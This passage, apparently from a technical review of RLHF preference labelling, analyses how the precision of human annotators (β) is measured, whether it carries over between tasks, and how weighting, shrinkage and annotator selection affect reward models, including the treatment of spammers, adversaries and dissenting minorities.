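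The researchers fitted β on four of the schemes, then used it to infer the fifth from the user's feedback. For demonstrations, the fitted β worked better than assuming a β of 1. For comparisons it made no detectable difference, because users were close to perfect. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

These results show that the same people can be much less precise in one task than in another, though the researchers built the interface to produce that difference. They also show that a β fitted on four scoring schemes is useful on a fifth. But the researchers compared each user's fitted β only with the default of 1, so the experiment can't show whether it works better than a single β fitted to all users. They did not publish the fitted values for individual users.

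Their most widely applicable finding is that overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it in simulations where they knew the true value. Suppose someone picks the worse of two routes, and the system is deciding whether that route is worse or better by one point. With a β of 0.5, the choice makes the wrong conclusion 1.6 times as likely as the right one. With a β of 5, the wrong conclusion becomes 148 times as likely, so one mistake can outweigh a lot of good evidence. If β is too low, the system only learns more slowly from correct choices.

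One simulation was an exception. In it, people were very precise at comparisons and very poor at demonstrations, but the system used a β of 1 for both, so it underestimated how useful comparisons were and requested the wrong kind of feedback. The finding also depends on a fixed reward scale, which the researchers imposed. In an ordinary reward model, doubling everyone's β just halves the scores, so the danger is overestimating β for some labellers relative to others.

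Another set of simulations modelled people with stable biases. Those who cared too little about later rewards had almost the same fitted β under every scoring scheme. The fitted β varied more between schemes for those who were too optimistic about where the dot would go. A labeller with a stable bias can therefore seem to have noise that depends on the task.

Later methods, such as those of Metz and colleagues, Horter and colleagues and E³mo-Bench, split β more finely, but they don't test whether a person's β on one task predicts their β on another.

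### What a test on two labelling tasks would need

None of these studies reports a β for each person on two different kinds of preference labelling. The grid experiment comes closest in design, because the same people gave two kinds of feedback with known rewards. But with seven people, an observed correlation of 0.5 between their two βs would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

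A proper test would first need enough repeats to tell people apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random on easy items, but not to rank ordinary labellers. Suppose a third of the labellers have a low β, a third a β of 1 and a third a high β, and that every pair has a gap of 1. The ICC of their self-agreement would be:

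| Pairs shown twice | β of 0.5, 1 and 2 | β of 0.7, 1 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

With 100 repeated pairs per task and the wider spread of β, a study of 200 people could estimate the correlation between tasks fairly well. If the true correlation were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.62. With 50 people, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.74, which is nearly the whole range from an artifact of the task to a strong general trait. If labellers differ only twofold in β, the study would need more repeats or more people.

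Each of the 200 people would make 400 judgements, or 80,000 in total. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, the judgements would cost $40,000. Repeating both tasks a few weeks later would double the cost, but without the repeat, a low correlation between tasks could mean only that people had changed in the meantime. As in the ratio test, everyone should judge the same pairs within each task.

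A company could collect most of these data during ordinary labelling work. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, each of five annotators rates 2,000 items, and repeating 5% of them gives 100 repeats per person. The repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If a company repeated items this way for a few hundred annotators who work on both summaries and code, it could compare each person's noise on the two tasks.

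## What weighting annotators by reliability gains or loses

A company that has measured each labeller's β can give more weight to the choices of more precise labellers. The possible gain depends on how much the labellers differ in precision. The weighting can also do harm if their precision has changed since the company measured it.

### What correct weights are worth

Suppose Cleo, with a β of 2, and Ben, with a β of 1, judge the same close pair. An analyst counts a vote for answer A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If A is better by a gap of 0.1, Cleo picks it 55% of the time and Ben 52.5%, so their votes average 0.1 and 0.05. In general, the average vote on a close pair is about β × gap / 2. The variance of each vote is about 1, since both people pick A about half the time.

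The analyst then adds up the votes, giving each person a weight. A good measure of the result is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average of the sum divided by its variance. It grows in proportion to the number of labels, so halving it is as bad as throwing away half the data. Leaving out a factor that is the same in every row, the results are:

| Weights for Cleo and Ben | Squared signal-to-noise ratio |
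|---|---|
| Correct: 2 and 1 | (2×2 + 1×1)² / (2² + 1²) = 5 |
| Equal: 1 and 1 | (1×2 + 1×1)² / (1² + 1²) = 4.5 |
| Swapped: 1 and 2 | (1×2 + 2×1)² / (1² + 2²) = 3.2 |

With a twofold difference in β, the company can lose more by weighting annotators wrongly than it can gain by weighting them correctly. Compared with equal weights, using the correct weights has the same effect as collecting 11% more labels, while swapping them has the same effect as discarding 29% of the labels.

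The best weights are proportional to β, so one of Cleo's labels should get twice the weight of one of Ben's, even though it carries as much information as four of his. Adding four of Ben's votes quadruples the signal but also doubles the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio only doubles, which makes it equal to that of one vote from Cleo. Fitting a model with a separate β for each annotator applies these weights automatically, because each label on a close pair then shifts the estimated rewards in proportion to the annotator's β.

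For a larger pool, let C be the standard deviation of β divided by its mean, and suppose that everyone labels equally many pairs. In units where the average β is 1, the average of β² is 1 + C². Correct weights then give a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 1 + C² per person and equal weights give 1, so

efficiency of equal weights = 1 / (1 + C²)

In a pool with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Cleo, with βs of 0.5, 1 and 2, C is 0.53 and equal weights are 78% efficient, meaning that 100 equally weighted labels are as informative as 78 ideally weighted ones. If the three groups have βs of 0.7, 1 and 1.4, equal weights are 93% efficient, and even knowing everyone's β exactly would save the company only 7% of its labels.

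### Weights from an earlier task

Now suppose that the weights come from an earlier task. Let ρ be the correlation between these weights and people's true βs on the new task, and let the weights have the same mean and spread as the βs. The average of weight × β is then 1 + ρC², and the average squared weight is 1 + C². Relative to ideal weights,

efficiency of transferred weights = ((1 + ρC²) / (1 + C²))²

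This beats equal weights only if ρ is greater than (√(1 + C²) − 1) / C². The threshold is just under 0.5 when people are alike, 0.47 for a pool of Anas, Bens and Cleos, and 0.41 when C is 1.

A developer can do better by shrinking the weights towards the average. If each weight keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from the average,

efficiency of shrunk weights = (1 + ρ²C²) / (1 + C²)

Since ρ² can't be negative, this is never worse than equal weights. For the pool of Anas, Bens and Cleos, the three options compare as follows:

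| ρ | Equal weights | Transferred weights | Shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 87% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 71% | 80% |
| 0 | 78% | 60% | 78% |

In the first example of unstable ranks, Ana, Ben and Cleo changed order, and ρ was −0.5. Their old weights would have been 44% efficient.

The guarantee for shrunk weights assumes that the developer knows ρ, but a rough guess is often enough. Keeping any fraction of the distance from equal weights below about 2ρ still beats equal weights. For example, if ρ is 0.3, keeping half the distance does slightly better than equal weights.

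An ICC from a retest differs from ρ because it compares two measurements that both contain error, whereas ρ compares measured weights with people's true βs. If nobody's β changes but measurement error lowers the retest correlation to 0.5, the measured weights correlate with the true βs at √0.5, or 0.71. But the same errors spread the measured values more widely than the true ones, which makes the weights too extreme.

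These two effects largely cancel. If both measurements contain equal amounts of error, unshrunk estimates beat equal weights when the retest correlation is above about 0.5, and the best fraction to keep is equal to the retest correlation. Retest ICCs for economic choices are around 0.5, close to this threshold. The correlation has to be measured between the two tasks in question, though.

The formulas also assume that people make independent errors, share the same tastes and compare answers of similar quality. When the gap in quality is wider, weighting votes in proportion to β is still the right way to decide which of two answers is better, because each vote shifts the log-odds by β × gap. But the efficiency figures no longer apply, since precise labellers make hardly any mistakes.

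### One number for each annotator

Most methods for weighting annotators avoid the transfer problem by estimating reliability from the same labels they weight. They still need each person's reliability to stay constant within that dataset.

An early example is CrowdBT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowd comparisons. As *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* explains, it gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the answer that the Bradley–Terry rule produces, and otherwise the annotator reports the opposite:

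P(A over B) = q × logit probability + (1 − q) × (1 − logit probability)

In CrowdBT, someone with a q of 1 follows the ordinary rule, someone with a q of 0.5 answers at random, and someone with a q of 0 reverses every answer. Its successors instead multiply the reward gap by a personal β. On close pairs, 2q − 1 acts like β, so a q of 0.75 has about the same effect as a β of 0.5. But on an obvious pair with a gap of 8, the annotator with a q of 0.75 is right 75% of the time, and the one with a β of 0.5 is right 98% of the time. CrowdBT therefore better describes people who lapse, while its successors suit people who struggle only with close calls.

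Both versions estimate a score for every item, so they can account for difficulty. Mistakes on a pair with nearly equal scores barely lower an annotator's estimated reliability. This works only if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough to put all the items on one scale.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that estimating each annotator's precision gives more accurate item scores than assuming that all annotators are equally precise, provided that their precision really differs and there is enough data. The data requirement matters because the model has to use some of the data to estimate the annotators' precision. The proof assumes that each annotator's precision is fixed, so it shows the benefit of modelling stable differences but doesn't show that annotators have them.

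They also compared several methods on a partly simulated dataset of 490 documents, in which annotators had judged which of two texts was harder to read. They scored each method by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the estimated ranking matches the true one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.340, CrowdBT scored 0.354, and models with a personal precision scored between 0.368 and 0.375. Ignoring ties, the models with a personal precision put between 68% and 69% of document pairs in the right order, compared with about 67% for plain Bradley–Terry. On squared error, plain Bradley–Terry did better than all of them. The dataset has about 20 judgements per annotator, which is very few for estimating each annotator's precision.

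### Confusion matrices and hard comparisons

Other methods give each annotator a confusion matrix, the table of error rates from the Dawid–Skene model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) applies this model to preference labels with three values (A is better, B is better, or a tie). An annotator's reliability score is the average of the probabilities of answering correctly when the truth is A, B or a tie.

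The Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty, so estimating these scores together with the true preferences doesn't ensure that they account for how difficult the comparisons were. The paper states that it does, and that annotators who labelled many ambiguous pairs will therefore not be penalised unfairly.

Two annotators with the same β can get different reliability estimates if their comparisons differ in difficulty. Suppose both have a β of 1, but one gets pairs with a gap of 2 and the other gets pairs with a gap of 0.5. Even if the procedure infers every true preference correctly, it sets each annotator's error rates to the observed shares of wrong labels, which makes the first annotator 88% accurate and the second 62%. Estimating truth and reliability together does not solve this, but assigning comparisons at random would.

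The third category creates another difficulty because, when the procedure classifies a very ambiguous pair as a tie, it counts anyone who picked a side as wrong. An annotator who always picks a side, and is right whenever one answer is better, gets 1, 1 and 0 on the three probabilities and a reliability of 0.67. The average reliability among the 227 annotators in MultiPref, one of the two datasets, was 0.646. The score therefore partly measures how willing people are to call a tie, even though the method drops the pairs it classifies as ties before training.

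Training on the remaining pairs improved results. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, a small Llama model's win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% with the full method, but only to 35.8% without the reliability estimates.

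The gain may also come from removing contested pairs, not only from better knowledge of the annotators. Simple averaging of the labels classified 12% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, while the reliability method classified 29% as ties and so removed many more contested pairs. The gain was also slightly larger, from 28.8% to 31.8%, on HelpSteer2, a dataset without annotator identities. There the researchers treated all labels listed first as one annotator's, all labels listed second as another's, and so on, and found systematic differences between these positions. But if different people filled the same position, its reliability can't be any one person's trait, and much of the gain probably came from removing contested pairs.

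Some MultiPref annotators had reliability scores below 0.4, which the researchers attribute mainly to how few pairs those annotators had labelled. Shrinkage would have kept their scores closer to the average until they had labelled more.

### Reliability that depends on context or background

Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF describes a 2026 method that gives each annotator a different β for each type of context and chooses the prompt and the annotator together. It assumes that an annotator's precision carries over between prompts of the same type, which is safer than assuming that it carries over to all prompts. But with ten types of context, the method has to estimate ten βs per annotator from the same number of labels that would otherwise be used to estimate one.

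Liu and colleagues tested their rationality function, which predicts β from an annotator's background, on 42,306 pairs of answers from PRISM. They estimated one reward function for everybody and a coefficient for each characteristic, such as age, education or familiarity with language models. The coefficient relative to the baseline was 0.28 for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English had almost no effect, with a coefficient of 0.01.

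A developer could use these coefficients to assign a β to new annotators before they label anything. This assumes that people with the same background are equally precise, and that the differences reflect precision rather than taste. If younger people liked different answers from older people, a model with one reward function could record that difference in taste as lower rationality. The reported confidence intervals are also only about 0.01 wide, because the method treats all pairs as independent even though many come from the same person scoring several answers to one prompt.

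### A weight for every comparison

If reliability changes from item to item, a developer can ignore who gave a label and weight each comparison separately. Horter and colleagues do this for cognitive biases, using the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. An annotator who avoids a bias that catches most people keeps nearly full weight on that item. The researchers simulated the biased choices in their tests, so they don't show how well the method would work on biases in real annotators.

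*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses CrowdBT's formula but gives each comparison its own q. Every q starts at 1, and the method lowers it only if the label strongly conflicts with the trained model's prediction. If the conflict is strong enough, q reaches 0 and the method reverses the label.

They also prove a limit on what a single label can reveal. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped, and that we know the true rewards. Even the best test of whether someone flipped it will be wrong with probability

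1 / (1 + exp(reward gap))

which is 44% for a gap of 0.25, 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Weights for single comparisons can therefore catch errors on obvious pairs but are almost useless on close ones. Knowing the annotator helps because it combines weak evidence from many labels. One wrong answer on a close pair says little about Ben, while a hundred answers begin to show how precise he is.

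Luo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels in a dataset. Their method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so undoing the artificial flips can't explain the whole benefit. The result doesn't depend on annotators being stable, and it is no evidence of whether they are.

### Adjusting for how people use a rating scale

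Some annotators give scores instead of choosing between answers, and they use the scale in different ways. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each person on top of an ordinary reward model:

score = slope × model's reward + offset + error

The offset is high for generous raters. The slope is how steeply a person's scores rise with the model's reward. It is the closest measure here to β, but it differs from β because someone who only uses scores between 40 and 60 will have a shallow slope however consistent they are.

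Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored answers from 0 to 100. With few scores per person, many of the individual lines were unreliable, so he shrank them towards the group average. The fraction of a person's estimated difference from the average that the method keeps is

variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of this person's estimate)

For offsets, the variance between people was about 116, and the variance of single scores around the line was about 552. After five scores, the error variance of a person's estimated offset is 552/5, or 110, and the method keeps 51% of their estimated difference from average. Someone who seems 20 points more generous than average is then treated as about 10 points more generous. After 20 scores, the method keeps 81%.

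On scores that the fitting had not used, the results were:

| | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Same line for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrunk lines reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using the same line for everyone. Personal offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%, and personal slopes alone by 0.74%. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for how generous each person is. This generosity is unrelated to choice noise and cancels out when one person compares two answers.

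Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person would prefer stayed at 68.34% after the adjustment. Raj shows that it had to, because shifting all of a person's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change their order. The adjustment therefore wouldn't help a company that collects only pairwise choices predict those choices.

People's rating habits carried over to later work. The gain was 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines on the earliest 80% of scores and tested them on the rest, and 5.88% when he tested them on new conversations, where offsets alone accounted for 4.70%. These conversations all came from the same project, so they are a weaker test than a new job would be. The results also cast doubt on using background as a substitute for measuring each person. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link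 to either slope or offset, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

Predictions became worse for 28% of participants. The method needed at least five scores per person to beat the common line, and did worse than it at around three. Without shrinkage, the method needed about 20 scores to match the common line.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also use β to decide who labels the next pair, and has more to gain or lose from that choice than from weighting. If a company spreads its labels evenly over Ana, Ben and Cleo and weights them equally, the squared signal-to-noise ratio per label on close pairs is the square of their average β, or 1.36. If Cleo does all the labelling, it is 4, so each label gives 2.9 times as much information as one from the even split.

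Selection also needs less stability than unshrunk weights do. If ρ is 0.5, Cleo's expected β on the next task falls halfway back to the average, to 1.58, but her labels are still worth about 1.8 times as much as labels spread over the three. In theory, selection helps at any positive correlation when all labels cost the same. Unequal weights waste part of the labels the company has already paid for, while selection only changes whom it buys the next ones from. However, selection means the reward model learns from fewer people, and a model trained only on Cleo's choices will learn her tastes too.

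The most precise labeller isn't always the most informative. If each labeller has their own β in Liu and colleagues' formula, a label's information about the size of the reward gap is β² × P × (1 − P). With a gap of 1, a label from Cleo provides about twice as much information as one from Ben. With a gap of 3, it provides only about a fifth as much, because Cleo would almost certainly pick the better answer whether the gap was 3 or 4. At that larger gap, a developer who already knows which answer is better and wants to know by how much would learn more from Ben.

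The selection methods in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* both treat a teacher's β as the same for every question. Success with simulated teachers whose β is constant shows that the methods work if β is stable, but a developer still needs to find out whether it is stable in real labellers.

### Spammers and adversaries

The case for weighting is stronger when some annotators contribute nothing or reverse their answers. The formula for equal weights shows how much stronger:

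| Annotators | C² | Efficiency of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with a β of 1, one spammer with a β of 0 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Three with a β of 1, one spammer with a β of 0 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Three with a β of 1, one adversary with a β of −1 | 3 | 25% |

If one in ten annotators clicks at random, a company loses only a tenth of its labels' value, and it can find most of them with a few questions that have obvious answers. An adversary who always chooses the worse answer does far more damage, but a negative weight makes that person's labels as useful as anyone else's.

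*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* tests such weights in simulations of robot control. In each group of four simulated experts, three had a β of 1 and the fourth had a β of either 0 or −1. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time despite an adversary with a β of −1. The best rival method reached about half that rate, and unweighted training hardly learned the task. When the fourth expert answered at random instead, every method learned and the differences were smaller, as the efficiencies of 25% and 75% would suggest. The rival methods look for individual bad labels, so they were not built to handle an expert who reverses every answer.

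The same paper compares a personal β with CrowdBT's q inside one reward model. The β version learned faster and ended with a higher score. But the simulated experts chose by the logit rule, which favoured the β version because it assumes the same rule. CrowdBT's q might be a better fit for real annotators who lapse.

Negative weights also make mistakes more harmful. If a company carried them over to a new task and gave the −1 to a reliable annotator while trusting the adversary, the four people's signals would cancel out and the efficiency would be zero. The paper doesn't test this, because every expert keeps the same β throughout a run. In one variant, the fourth expert reversed answers only on a random quarter or half of the comparisons, and the method gave this person a weight near or slightly above zero. That weight is sensible for someone erratic, but the variant doesn't test someone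 who is reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. The paper leaves trust that varies with context to future work.

Only some of the tests of these methods use real people's labels:

| Source | What gets its own reliability or calibration | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* | Each expert | Simulated experts with a fixed β |
| Xie and colleagues | Each annotator | Partly simulated for the comparison with plain Bradley–Terry |
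| Horter and colleagues | Each comparison | Simulated biased choices |
| Luo and colleagues | Each comparison | Artificially flipped labels |
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* | Each annotator | Real labels, but one dataset has no annotator identities |
| Liu and colleagues | Each background profile | Real PRISM scores turned into pairs |
| Raj | Each annotator's use of the scale | Real scores |

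None of the tests on real labels measures someone's precision on one kind of work and uses it to weight their labels on another.

### Dissenters lose influence

A simulated adversary is wrong by definition because the researchers know the true reward, but a real annotator who often disagrees with the others may be a dissenter like Dana.

The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* cannot tell reliable experts from adversaries by their labels alone, because reversing all the rewards and all the βs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Training starts by trusting everyone equally, and the larger group then determines whether the learned reward is correct or reversed. In simulations with ten experts, the method found the true reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries. In a group with one reliable expert and three adversaries, it learned the reversed reward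 every time and treated the reliable expert as an adversary.

Milder weights also favour the majority. Suppose seven annotators share one taste and three share Dana's, and the two groups prefer different answers on 30% of pairs. Everyone picks the answer they prefer 95% of the time. If an analyst measures accuracy by agreement with the majority's taste, the seven score 95% and the three score 68%. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy gives the seven a weight of 2.9 each and the three 0.75 each. The minority's share of the total vote falls from 30% to 10%, although its members are no noisier than anyone else.

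This can distort a reward model even on pairs where the majority would win anyway. Ignoring the few slips, a 70–30 split implies a reward gap of 0.85 under the Bradley–Terry rule, while a 90–10 split implies a gap of 2.2. The model would learn that the majority's answer is much better, though only the minority's weight has changed. Luo and colleagues' method could go further and reverse some of the minority's labels if the model's predictions contradicted them strongly enough.

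Shrinkage keeps dissenters from getting extreme weights, but it can also hide them. Raj points out that it affects people with few ratings most. If many of them belong to underrepresented groups, shrinkage will make them look more typical than they are, so he recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by basing weights on self-agreement, since Dana repeats her own choices as reliably as the majority repeat theirs. This leaves open how much her taste should count. Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide what to estimate, such as an average preference, the preferences of a subgroup, or a separate reward for each person. Dana should count as much as any equally consistent annotator in an average preference, while a model that learns a separate reward for each person should learn where she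 disagrees with the others.
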